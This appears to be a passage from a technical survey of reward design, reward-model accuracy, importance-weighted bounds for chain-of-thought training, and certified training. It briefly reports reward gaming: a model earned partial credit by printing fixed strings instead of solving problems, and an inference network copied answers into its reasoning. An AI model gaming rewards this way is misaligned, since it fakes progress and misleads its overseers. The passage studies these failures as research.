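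*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a reward that contained no errors. The goal was a policy that solved a task if it could and otherwise chose a safe fallback, so the reward was 1 for success, $c$ for the fallback and 0 for an error. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, a network with 4 million parameters trained with RLOO soon always went to that square for every tested $c$ of 0.3 or more. At 0.2 it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it stopped using the fallback. Language models trained on mathematics with RLOO could also end up abstaining on every problem.

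The logit dynamics explain why $c$ matters so much. The fallback gains probability whenever $c$ exceeds the policy's average reward, and early in training that average is low. Arora and colleagues indeed found that RLOO could learn a useful policy when $c$ was below the current success rate. They replaced expected reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E) ,$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. The derivative of $\log p_S$ divides by $p_S$, so rare successes get a large weight and the gradient doesn't vanish when the policy almost always falls back. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of answers, at a cost of 3.1 percentage points in success compared with ordinary training on binary rewards.

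### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy that ignores some of the benign errors. A comparison between a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$ counts as correct if

$$r_{\text{RM}}(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r_{\text{RM}}(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\big\} ,$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average proxy reward of ten outputs sampled from the policy. A reward model can thus rank a pair the wrong way round without penalty, provided that the rejected output scores below the policy's average and would lose probability anyway. The score depends on the policy and is never lower than ordinary accuracy.

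To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, with four outputs per prompt and three runs per combination. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. The table is derived from their published gains and accuracies. The "lost gain" columns show how much of the largest available gain in true reward is lost by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy of each kind.

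| Language model | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, harm-aware | Lost gain, ordinary | Lost gain, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama models. It could hardly make a difference for Qwen, because it was identical to ordinary accuracy for 10 of the 13 reward models and almost identical for the rest. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction training, so its typical outputs presumably score so low that few rejected outputs score lower. For OLMo, selecting by harm-aware accuracy gave a worse reward model than selecting by ordinary accuracy.

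The best correlation is just under 0.4, but with 13 reward models a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero. The theory makes the direction of the improvement plausible, but these data can't establish its size. Weighting each comparison by the probability of its outputs, as the second row of the table of errors would suggest, did not help consistently.

Both ordinary and harm-aware accuracy can fail to identify a reward model that greatly lowers the true reward. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13 reward models. It raised the true reward of OLMo by 0.281, the largest gain from any reward model, but lowered that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945 and that of Qwen by 0.969. When a GPT model compared the trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the original, it preferred the trained version less than 1% of the time. Yet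 the harm-aware accuracy of InternLM2-1.8B-Reward for that policy was 85.0%, the same as that of a reward model that raised the true reward by 0.389. A few badly overrated outputs could cause such a large drop while hardly affecting an average over 500 comparisons.

ArmoRM both labelled the comparisons and scored the trained policies, so the correlations measure agreement with ArmoRM, not with people. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with a different ground-truth model and with the GPT judge, so a quirk of ArmoRM is a less likely explanation, but human judgement remains untested. The comparisons also used prompts from the policy's own training set, which favoured both measures of accuracy. Both predicted the gains much less well when the comparisons came from RewardBench 2.

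### Partial credit for partly correct answers

The same reasoning applies to tasks with a rule-based check, where the designer chooses the reward. If only a fully correct answer counts, any reward for a partly correct one is an error relative to the ground truth, and it may cause the policy to get stuck producing mediocre outputs.

Shang and colleagues tested this by adding two constraints to each prompt. In one dataset, a response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with two different rewards. One gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the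 two constraints were about equally likely to be satisfied initially, both rewards tended to work. Experiments with a Llama model and an OLMo model gave similar results.

However, even in the setting where all-or-nothing rewards beat partial credit, the policy learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses early on. With some other pairs of constraints, the policy learned both quickly under partial credit, even though one was initially much harder than the other, and in some of these cases the all-or-nothing reward failed. Starting probabilities alone therefore don't determine which reward is better.

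Results from programming tasks are similarly mixed. *Agnostics* (2025) gave Qwen3 4B a reward of 0.2 for Lua programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong answer, and the model's final scores were lower than without that reward. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string. This bad output earned a middling reward but brought the policy no closer to a solution. *Beyond Binary* (2026) rewarded the share of tests that a program passed, which is a more informative signal, but using this reward alone worked less well than rewarding only complete solutions, especially on harder benchmarks.

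Partial credit is easiest to justify when complete successes almost never occur, because an all-or-nothing reward then gives every output in a group a score of zero. For this reason, *T1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, rewards each check passed. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model with 4 billion parameters could not solve a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised that share for about 100 steps before it levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

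Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the two rewards in sequence, starting with partial credit and then rewarding only complete solutions. After the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit had made complete solutions just common enough to sample, and removing it meant the model was no longer rewarded for incomplete ones.

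## Training chains of thought on importance-weighted bounds

Reasoning models write intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several recent methods treat this chain as a hidden variable and train on an importance-weighted bound. If Rainforth and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to these methods, a tighter bound should help the network that models the data but weaken the gradient of any separate inference network.

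### A correct answer as the data

A language model with parameters $\theta$ reads a prompt $x$, writes a chain of thought $z$ with probability $\pi_\theta(z|x)$, and then gives an answer. Let $a$ be the known correct answer. Its total probability is

$$\pi_\theta(a|x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z|x)\,\pi_\theta(a|x,z) .$$

This has the same form as the probability of an image in a latent-variable model, with the correct answer in place of the image and the chain of thought in place of the hidden cause. The sum runs over every possible chain, so nobody can compute it exactly. If only an exact match with $a$ counts as success, $\pi_\theta(a|x)$ is also the policy's success rate. Maximising its logarithm then has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

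Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, built a training method on this view and called it JEPO, for Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimisation. It samples chains from the language model itself, so the proposal distribution and the model's own distribution over chains cancel in the importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(z|x)\,\pi_\theta(a|x,z)}{\pi_\theta(z|x)} = \pi_\theta(a|x,z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{w_1 + \dots + w_K}{K}\right] .$$

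Computing a weight takes one pass of the model over the reference answer. The method needs no program to check answers, so it can be used on long mathematical proofs.

The single-sample bound can misrank policies by success rate, because it heavily penalises a policy for even a few chains that make the correct answer very unlikely. Suppose one policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after 90% of its chains and one in a million after the rest, while another always gives it 0.3. The first succeeds 81% of the time and the second 30%. But the single-sample bound is −1.48 for the first and −1.20 for the second, because the logarithm of one in a million is −13.8. With $K=4$ the bounds are −0.23 and −1.20, so the first policy correctly ranks higher.

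### Signal and noise in the JEPO gradient

The parameters $\theta$ affect both which chains the model samples and how probable the correct answer is after each one. Write $\hat Z$ for the average of the $K$ weights and $s_k = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_k|x)$ for the score of chain $k$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \log \hat Z \;+\; \nabla_\theta \log \hat Z\right] ,$$

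where the second term holds the sampled chains fixed. The first term is a score-function gradient in which all $K$ chains share the reward $\log \hat Z$. The second is a supervised loss that raises the probability of the correct answer, mostly after chains that already make it likely.

As $K$ grows, the exact gradient approaches $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|x)$, which is generally not zero. Theorem 1's vanishing-gradient result applies only to parameters absent from the target. JEPO has no such parameters, because the model being fitted also proposes the chains.

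At large $K$, $\log \hat Z$ is close to $\log Z$, where $Z = \pi_\theta(a|x)$, so the first term contains $\log Z$ times the sum of the scores. Scores average to zero, so this part doesn't change the expected gradient, but it adds noise because a sum of $K$ independent scores has a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt K$. Without a control variate, the noise grows as $\sqrt K$ while the mean converges, so the SNR falls as $1/\sqrt K$.

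Tang and colleagues subtract from each chain's reward the logarithm of the average weight of the other chains. This leave-one-out control variate leaves the mean gradient unchanged. What remains of the reward is approximately

$$\log \hat Z - \log \bar w_{-k} \;\approx\; \frac{w_k - \bar w_{-k}}{K Z} ,$$

where $\bar w_{-k}$ is the average weight of the others. The large shared constant $\log Z$ has gone. The sum now has $K$ terms of order $1/K$, so its noise falls as $1/\sqrt K$ and the SNR rises as $\sqrt K$.

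Suppose a chain is good with probability 0.2, and the correct answer has probability 0.9 after a good chain and 0.1 after a bad one. The table gives exact values for the gradient with respect to the log-odds of writing a good chain, which quickly diverge between the two versions.

| $K$ | Mean gradient | Noise, no control variate | Noise, leave-one-out | SNR, no control variate | SNR, leave-one-out |
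|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | – | 1.61 | – |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.13 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 1.67 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 2.18 |

At $K=2$ the control variate doesn't help, because it is computed from only one other chain. By $K=8$ it cuts the noise sevenfold. The tighter bound's SNR is only slightly lower than the looser bound's with the same number of chains. For the looser bound, averaging two, four or eight single-sample gradients, with their own leave-one-out control variate, gives SNRs of 0.69, 1.17 and 1.78.

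This control variate is the same as VIMCO's with the arithmetic mean, which makes the SNR of the gradient estimate for a separate inference network fall as $1/\sqrt K$. For such a network, the derivative of $q_\phi$ inside the weights cancels the informative part of the reward, $w_k/(KZ)$. In JEPO, the sampler is not a separate network and its distribution has already dropped out of the weights, so this part remains and the same estimator gives the opposite result.

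When Tang and colleagues introduce the control variate, they cite Rainforth and colleagues for the observation that the first term tends to have high variance as the number of samples increases. That is true of this estimator, but Theorem 1 is about reparameterised gradients, whose variance falls as $K$ grows. The rising variance in JEPO comes from using a score-function gradient without a control variate.

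### Results on MATH

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on MATH, a dataset of competition problems with short answers. They used 7,500 problems for training and 2,500 for testing. The main comparison used the 8-billion-parameter model and four chains per prompt for every method. One version of JEPO averaged four single-sample gradients, and the other put all four weights inside one logarithm. The third method was ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards from a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent.

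The tighter, four-sample bound did noticeably better than the single-sample bound. It roughly matched reinforcement learning on the test problems, although reinforcement learning scored higher on the training problems. The four-sample bound also correlated more strongly with the training reward, the target for which both bounds are surrogates.

As $K$ rose from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy kept improving. This is weaker evidence that tightness helps, because a larger $K$ appears to have meant more chains per update, which reduces noise regardless of the bound. The comparison also plots reward against KL divergence rather than training time, so it doesn't show that learning was faster. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the multi-sample version reached about 70% on the test set, modestly above reinforcement learning with a similar amount of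 computation.

These results fit the theorem's prediction for a generative network, but the update that Tang and colleagues ran was not quite the gradient of the bound. They divided the advantages by their standard deviation and clipped them to between −1 and 1, which removes the factor of $1/K$. On MATH they also found that the supervised term worked best with a weight between 0 and 0.01. The two versions of JEPO therefore differed mainly in the reward for each chain, which was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability for the looser bound and roughly the probability itself for the tighter one. The logarithm rewards a chain that gives the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand far more than a chain that gives it one in a million, though both are useless. Some of the benefit of the tighter bound probably comes from ignoring that difference.

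The supervised term mattered much more on proofs. Without it, the model's final likelihood on held-out proofs was worse. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought for a proof is often only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof.

### A separate inference network

Sampling chains from the model itself is wasteful when the model seldom solves the problem. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second language model that sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a chain of thought leading to it. This second model is an inference network $q_\phi(z|x,a)$ in the original sense, with its own parameters, and Theorem 1 applies to it most directly.

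They used the importance-weighted bound only for the reasoning model. They trained the inference network by minimising the forward KL divergence from the true posterior over chains to $q_\phi$, much as in reweighted wake-sleep. The reasoning model writes several chains without seeing the answer, and each chain gets a weight equal to how often it leads to a correct answer. The inference network then learns to imitate the chains in proportion to their weights.

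This avoids the vanishing gradient of the bound, but Zhou and colleagues chose it because training the inference network on the bound gave unexpected behaviour in pilot experiments. They attribute this to the network seeing the answer, which means it can collapse into shortcuts such as copying the answer into the chain. A copied answer makes success nearly certain, so it raises the bound unless the reasoning model assigns the chain a very low probability. The forward divergence prevents this because its training chains come from a model that has not seen the answer. The explanation applies equally at $K=1$, so the pilot experiments are not evidence that tightening the bound weakened the gradient.

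They tested the method on Qwen models with about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, each with a worked solution from a stronger model. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on those solutions. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the range covers the results from two prompt templates.

| Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Variational reasoning |
|---|---|---|
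| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.35 | 55.72 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.54 | 62.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.91 | 47.94–48.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70.34 | 72.01 |

The inference network was important to this gain. When Zhou and colleagues replaced its chains with chains from the initial reasoning model, the score for Qwen3-4B-Base dropped from 55.72 to 48.18, below the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

The contribution of the multi-sample bound is harder to see. The inference network generated eight chains per problem, but the main runs kept only the highest-weighted one and added it to the original training data. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000 problems used all eight. Without the original data, weighting all eight chains scored 45.41, compared with 43.67 for the highest-weighted chain alone. With the original data mixed in, weighting all eight had no advantage, scoring 44.16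 compared with 44.48.

The weights used in training also differ from those in the bound. Each weight in the bound contains the ratio $\pi_\theta(z|x)/q_\phi(z|x,a)$, a product over thousands of tokens. If two chains of 5,000 tokens differ in this ratio by an average of 1% per token, their weights differ by a factor of about $e^{50}$, and one chain gets almost all the weight. Zhou and colleagues replaced the ratio with the geometric mean of its per-token ratios, which shrinks that factor to about 1.01. Several chains then contribute, but adding more is no longer guaranteed to tighten a bound on the success rate. The remaining differences in weight come mostly from how often each chain leads to a correct answer.

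In the 1,000-problem setting, raising $K$ from 1 to 32 tended to improve accuracy further. The inference network was already trained and stayed fixed, so only the reasoning model's gradient changed with $K$. Like the MATH results, this supports the favourable half of the theorem.

### A proposal retrained between rounds

*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, July 2026) applies the bound to experts that act well but cannot explain their actions, such as poker solvers. The expert's action is the data, and the reasoning behind it is the hidden variable. A language model takes the game state and a rough description of the expert's strategy, and writes eight candidate explanations. The method keeps up to two that most increase the model's own probability of choosing the expert's action, and trains the model on them.

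LeAct keeps the proposal fixed within a round and, between rounds, trains it to reproduce the explanations that were selected. The proposal shares its parameters with the model that plays, so training either one changes both. No gradient of the bound reaches the proposal, so LeAct avoids the weak signal described by Theorem 1, and experiments with LeAct cannot test for it.

Yang and colleagues write that the SNR of the bound's gradient for the proposal falls as the proposal approaches the true posterior, and that computing this gradient for a language model takes a lot of compute. This effect differs from the one in Theorem 1 because it arises even at $K=1$. The corrections they name, by Roeder and colleagues and by Tucker and colleagues, do not work for text, so a language model would need a correction designed for discrete hidden causes, such as OVIS.

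Retraining the proposal separately may be unnecessary. In one poker experiment, training only on the forward task, from game state to explanation and action, worked better than training on both tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise from the second task.

On a version of Leduc poker with about 80,000 decision states, the method's exploitability was 0.092, compared with 0.501 for a method that samples explanations without showing the model the expert's action. Exploitability measures how much an ideal opponent could gain against the policy, so lower is better. The number of candidates was eight throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how the bound's tightness affects performance.

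LeAct also omits the ratio that Zhou and colleagues tempered, which removes the penalty on explanations that only a model with access to the answer would write. Such explanations did appear in one variant that trained on the model's own actions instead of the expert's, where 93.6% of the explanations restated the expert's strategy word for word. On a smaller version of Leduc poker, that variant's exploitability was 1.06, compared with 0.16 for the standard method.

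One could test the unfavourable half of Theorem 1 on chains of thought by freezing a reasoning model, training a separate inference network on the bound itself, and measuring the SNR of that network's gradient at several values of $K$. As $K$ increases, the SNR should fall with the leave-one-out control variate and rise with OVIS, provided that the chains are short enough or the inference network fits closely enough to keep any single weight from dominating.

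## Whether the two findings have a common cause

In both findings, a surrogate moves closer to its target and a network that trains on it learns more slowly. An argument for a single cause has three premises:

1. A better surrogate has a smaller exact gradient.
2. The noise in the estimated gradient does not shrink as fast.
3. Training therefore slows down.

All three can be true for the inference network. For reward models, higher accuracy does not generally mean a smaller gradient, and the proof of slow training does not involve noise.

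### The size of the exact gradient

Rainforth and colleagues proved that the exact gradient for the inference network shrinks as $1/K$ when $K$ is large. At smaller $K$, the gradient can grow as $K$ increases. In the earlier example, two hidden causes are equally likely, but the inference network proposes the second only 1% of the time. The table gives the exact gradient for this example with respect to the log-odds of proposing the second cause.

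| $K$ | Gap between bound and target | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.106 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Increasing the number of samples $K$ from one to ten tightens the bound and triples the gradient, because the tighter bound penalises the neglected cause more heavily. The gradient does not fall below the ELBO's until $K$ is in the hundreds, so even here a better surrogate has a smaller gradient only once the bound is fairly tight.

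The gradient with respect to $\phi$ eventually shrinks because the target, $\log p_\theta(x)$, does not contain $\phi$. Reward models have no counterpart to this, because the expected ground-truth reward depends on the policy's parameters. As a proxy's rewards approach the true ones, its gradient approaches that of the ground truth, which is generally not zero. Ranking accuracy doesn't determine the size of the gradient either, since Razin and colleagues proved that at almost every level of accuracy there are reward models from which a policy learns quickly and others from which it learns slowly.

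A more accurate reward model therefore gives a smaller gradient only in particular cases, chiefly when the ground truth barely separates the policy's likely outputs. The Pythia experiment was such a case, since the normalised ground-truth reward had a lower variance than any of the five trained proxies. But among those five, the ones that ranked the policy's outputs more accurately had higher variance, so greater accuracy came with lower variance only when the proxies were compared with the ground truth. The ground truth was also another reward model, ArmoRM, so the experiment can't show how often human preferences separate a policy's likely outputs this weakly.

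### Noise and the speed of training

For the inference network, noise shrinks more slowly than the gradient with the standard reparameterised estimator but not with the doubly reparameterised one, although both estimate the gradient of the same bound. For reward models, it depends on why the reward variance is low. Multiplying every reward by a small constant shrinks the gradient and the noise equally, whereas noise from an inconsistent judge stays the same size. Razin and colleagues warn against confusing reward variance with the variance of a gradient estimate.

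*SPEED-RL* gives a lower bound on improvement that depends on both the size of the exact gradient and the SNR, so small gradients and noisy gradients are separate problems. Razin and colleagues' theorem is about the size of the gradient, and Rainforth and colleagues' theorem is mainly about the SNR.

There is also evidence that training slows down in both cases. PIWAE beat IWAE on IWAE's own objective, and Pythia learned slowly from the accurate but flat reward model. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes a slowdown that fits neither account, in which a policy with exact gradients and high initial reward variance can still stall on a mediocre output.

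Choosing a tighter bound or a more accurate reward model may mean accepting a weaker signal in exchange for a better direction, though the signal weakens for different reasons in the two cases. At large $K$, the inference network's exact gradient points towards lower variance of the importance weights. A policy trained with an accurate reward model reaches a given ground-truth reward while moving less far from the initial policy.

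### The RLHF objective as a variational bound

The mathematics of the two problems is closer than this comparison suggests. For one prompt, let

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\lambda}\big], \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z} ,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy under the KL penalty. Solving the second equation for the reward gives $r(y) = \lambda\log Z + \lambda\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Substituting this into the RLHF objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

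$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the ELBO, a log-probability minus a KL divergence from a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives it by defining an event, "this output is optimal", whose probability given an output is $e^{r/\lambda}$. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from every reward ensures this without changing $\pi^*$.) The two problems then correspond as follows.

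| Variational autoencoder | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Hidden cause $z$ | Output $y$ |
| Distribution $p(z)$ before seeing the data | Initial policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Probability of the data given $z$ | $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ |
| Inference network $q_\phi$ | Policy $\pi$ |
| Posterior $p_\theta(z\mid x)$ | Best policy $\pi^*$ |
| Log-evidence $\log p_\theta(x)$ | $\log Z$ |

The policy corresponds to the inference network, the one Rainforth and colleagues found to be harmed by tighter bounds. *Follow the Winners*, an October 2026 paper on fine-tuning, uses the same identity and adds that the bound is tight only at $\pi^*$, and only if the network can represent that policy.

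Changing the reward model does not correspond to changing $K$. The reward appears in both $Z$ and $\pi^*$, so a new reward model changes the target and the posterior together, much as a new generative network would. To imitate a larger $K$, one would keep the reward model fixed and average $K$ weights $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\lambda}/\pi(y)$ inside a logarithm. As $K$ grows, that objective approaches $\lambda\log Z$, which does not depend on the policy, and the policy's exact gradient shrinks as $1/K$. Theorem 1 of Rainforth and colleagues therefore has a counterpart in RLHF, but Razin and colleagues studied the effect of changing the reward model.

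Korbak and colleagues distinguish between fine-tuning that fails because the target distribution may not capture people's preferences and fine-tuning that fails because the trained policy may approximate that distribution badly. The reward model's accuracy affects the first problem and reward variance affects the second, which is one way to see why neither can replace the other. Tightening a variational bound, unlike making a reward model more accurate, does not change the target.

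The identity also describes an idealised objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective. Many practitioners limit the KL divergence by stopping early instead of using an explicit penalty, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result still holds in that case.

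### How much there is to gain

The identity gives reward variance a second meaning. At the start of training $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the gap between the objective and its maximum is $\lambda\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$. Expanding $\log Z$ for rewards that are small compared with $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*) \approx \frac{\text{Var}[r]}{2\lambda} .$$

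If the approximation holds, low reward variance means both that the gradient is small and that there is little to gain under that proxy. Slow training then makes little difference to the training objective, but it could still lead to a much lower ground-truth reward, which the formula does not contain.

The approximation fails when $\lambda$ is small, especially when the best outputs are rare. It fails badly in the three-output example from the section on reward variance, where Model 1 is perfectly accurate but gives the two common outputs nearly equal rewards, while Model 2 is less accurate and gives them very different rewards.

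| Reward model | $\lambda$ | Reward variance | Approximate gap | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0.0098 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.2365 | 0.118 | 0.122 |
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.0098 | 0.049 | 0.522 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.2365 | 1.182 | 0.511 |

At $\lambda=0.1$, the policy can gain as much under Model 1 as under Model 2, despite a 24-fold difference in reward variance, so slow training forgoes a real improvement. Nearly all of Model 1's potential gain comes from an excellent output that the policy produces 1% of the time.

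Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this formula to decide which problems a model should train on. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, they state that $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)$ is at least $p(1-p)/(2\lambda^2)$. This bound does not hold in general. At $p=0.5$, the exact divergence is $\log\cosh(1/(2\lambda))$, which is always below the claimed minimum. With $\lambda=0.1$, the divergence is 4.3, but the claimed minimum is 12.5.

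The formula is still a fair approximation when $\lambda$ is large. The method it inspired, training only on problems of intermediate difficulty, gave gains of up to 12% in fewer than half the steps of ordinary GRPO. The amount left to gain doesn't explain this well, though. At $\lambda=0.1$ this gap is 0.65 for a problem the policy solves 5% of the time and 0.43 for one it solves half the time. But the harder problem has a weaker gradient, which more likely explains the benefit of filtering.

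The small-reward approximation may also explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy during RLHF training, which Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. In the approximation, the best policy for a given $\lambda$ gains $\text{Var}[r]/\lambda$ in reward at a KL divergence of $\text{Var}[r]/(2\lambda^2)$, so the gain is $\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}[r]\cdot\text{KL}}$. This explains the square root only close to the initial policy, and only if training passes near the best policies for successive values of $\lambda$.

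### Values, rankings and slopes

A weaker explanation might cover both findings: neither tightness nor accuracy determines the gradient at the current parameters. Tightness measures how close the bound's value is to the log-likelihood, and accuracy measures how often the reward model ranks outputs correctly. Adding a small, fast ripple such as $0.01\sin(1000u)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its derivative by as much as 10. Similarly, dividing every reward by 100 leaves the rankings unchanged but makes the gradient of the expected reward 100 times smaller.

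Research on optimising computationally demanding functions offers direct evidence that gradients matter. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) fitted neural networks to approximate such functions and used them to propose steps. The optimiser accepted 70% of the proposed steps when the networks were trained on gradients as well as values, and 15% when they were trained on values alone. With noisy simulations the rate was 16%, because estimating gradients from differences between noisy runs amplified the noise. This happened even though averaging ten runs had kept the values clean.

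The weaker explanation fits reward models well, although a stricter measure of accuracy would constrain the gradient. For a tabular policy, the absolute differences between the gradients from two reward functions, summed over the logits, are at most the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards on the policy's own outputs. A proxy that closely matches the true rewards of those outputs, up to a constant, therefore has nearly the true gradient. Such a proxy will also be nearly flat across those outputs if the true reward is flat.

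The fit is worse for the inference network, because tightness does limit the gradient of a smooth lower bound. Let $h\ge 0$ be the gap, and suppose that its slope changes at a rate of at most $C$. Then

$$\|\nabla h\| \le \sqrt{2Ch} .$$

If the slope were any steeper, a downhill step of length $\|\nabla h\|/C$ would make the gap negative, which is impossible for a lower bound. For the ripple, $C$ is 10,000, so the slope can be steep even when the gap is tiny. If $C$ stays bounded as the gap closes, the gradient of the bound must approach the gradient of its target. This is desirable for the generative network, but the target's gradient with respect to the inference network's parameters is zero, so a very tight bound must be nearly flat in those parameters.

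Tightening the bound shrinks the exact gradient of the inference network because closeness in value constrains the slope. Ranking accuracy puts no such constraint on a reward model, so an accurate one can be flat. The weaker explanation is right about the noise, since two gradient estimators for the same bound can have signal-to-noise ratios that differ by a factor of hundreds. In both findings, the measure of quality (tightness or accuracy) leaves out the gradient estimate that the optimiser actually uses.

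### Tight relaxations in certified training

Certified training offers a test of these explanations outside variational inference and RLHF. It aims to produce a classifier that provably keeps the same prediction under any small change to an image. Computing the worst-case loss over all such changes is NP-complete, so training minimises an upper bound on that loss, computed from a simplified description of the network called a convex relaxation. The loosest common relaxation, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take.

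Training with tighter relaxations usually produces worse networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small network on MNIST with several relaxations. Training with IBP made 86.8% of test predictions provably robust, compared with 70.2% for CROWN, the tightest relaxation in the group.

They also proved that optimisation must be responsible, at least for some pairs of relaxations. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network under the tighter one is at least as provably robust. Yet hBox, which is strictly tighter than IBP, reached only 83.7%. Training therefore missed better parameters that existed, much as IWAE's training missed the parameters that PIWAE found.

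The mechanism is different, however. Jovanović and colleagues blame jumps in the loss and a property they call sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. In a toy network, CROWN's bound on one output is 1 when a weight $w$ is between −1 and 0, and $w$ when it is between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on this bound from $w=0.5$ will move $w$ down until a step takes it below zero, where the bound jumps to 1 and the gradient is zero, so descent cannot bring $w$ back.

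A controlled experiment supports the view that jumps in a bound can make training worse. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP, then made versions that were strictly tighter than the loosened bound but contained jumps. At one setting, the smooth loosened bound reached 77.3% accuracy. The version with the fewest jumps did slightly better, at 79.6%, but the version with the most fell to 11.3%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

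If the loss surface causes the problem, smoothing it should make the tighter relaxations useful. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. They estimated the smoothed gradient either with PGPE, which needs only loss values, or with RGS, which also uses gradients. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct and provably robust. DeepPoly is mathematically the same as CROWN.

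| Relaxation, from loosest to tightest | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With either kind of smoothing, the tightest relaxation did best. As with the doubly reparameterised gradient, a change to the optimisation let a tight surrogate work. The improvement over ordinary IBP training was only 0.65 points, however. IBP also initially led DeepPoly by 1.2 points, compared with 16.6 in the earlier study, so smoothing had a smaller gap to close. The amount of smoothing also matters, because the loss became almost flat when Balauca and colleagues averaged over larger changes to the weights.

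Certified training fits the weaker explanation better than the inference network does. The slope's rate of change is unbounded at a jump, so a small gap does not limit how steep the slope can be. But explaining the certified training result requires neither a vanishing gradient nor sampling noise.

### Mutual-information bounds

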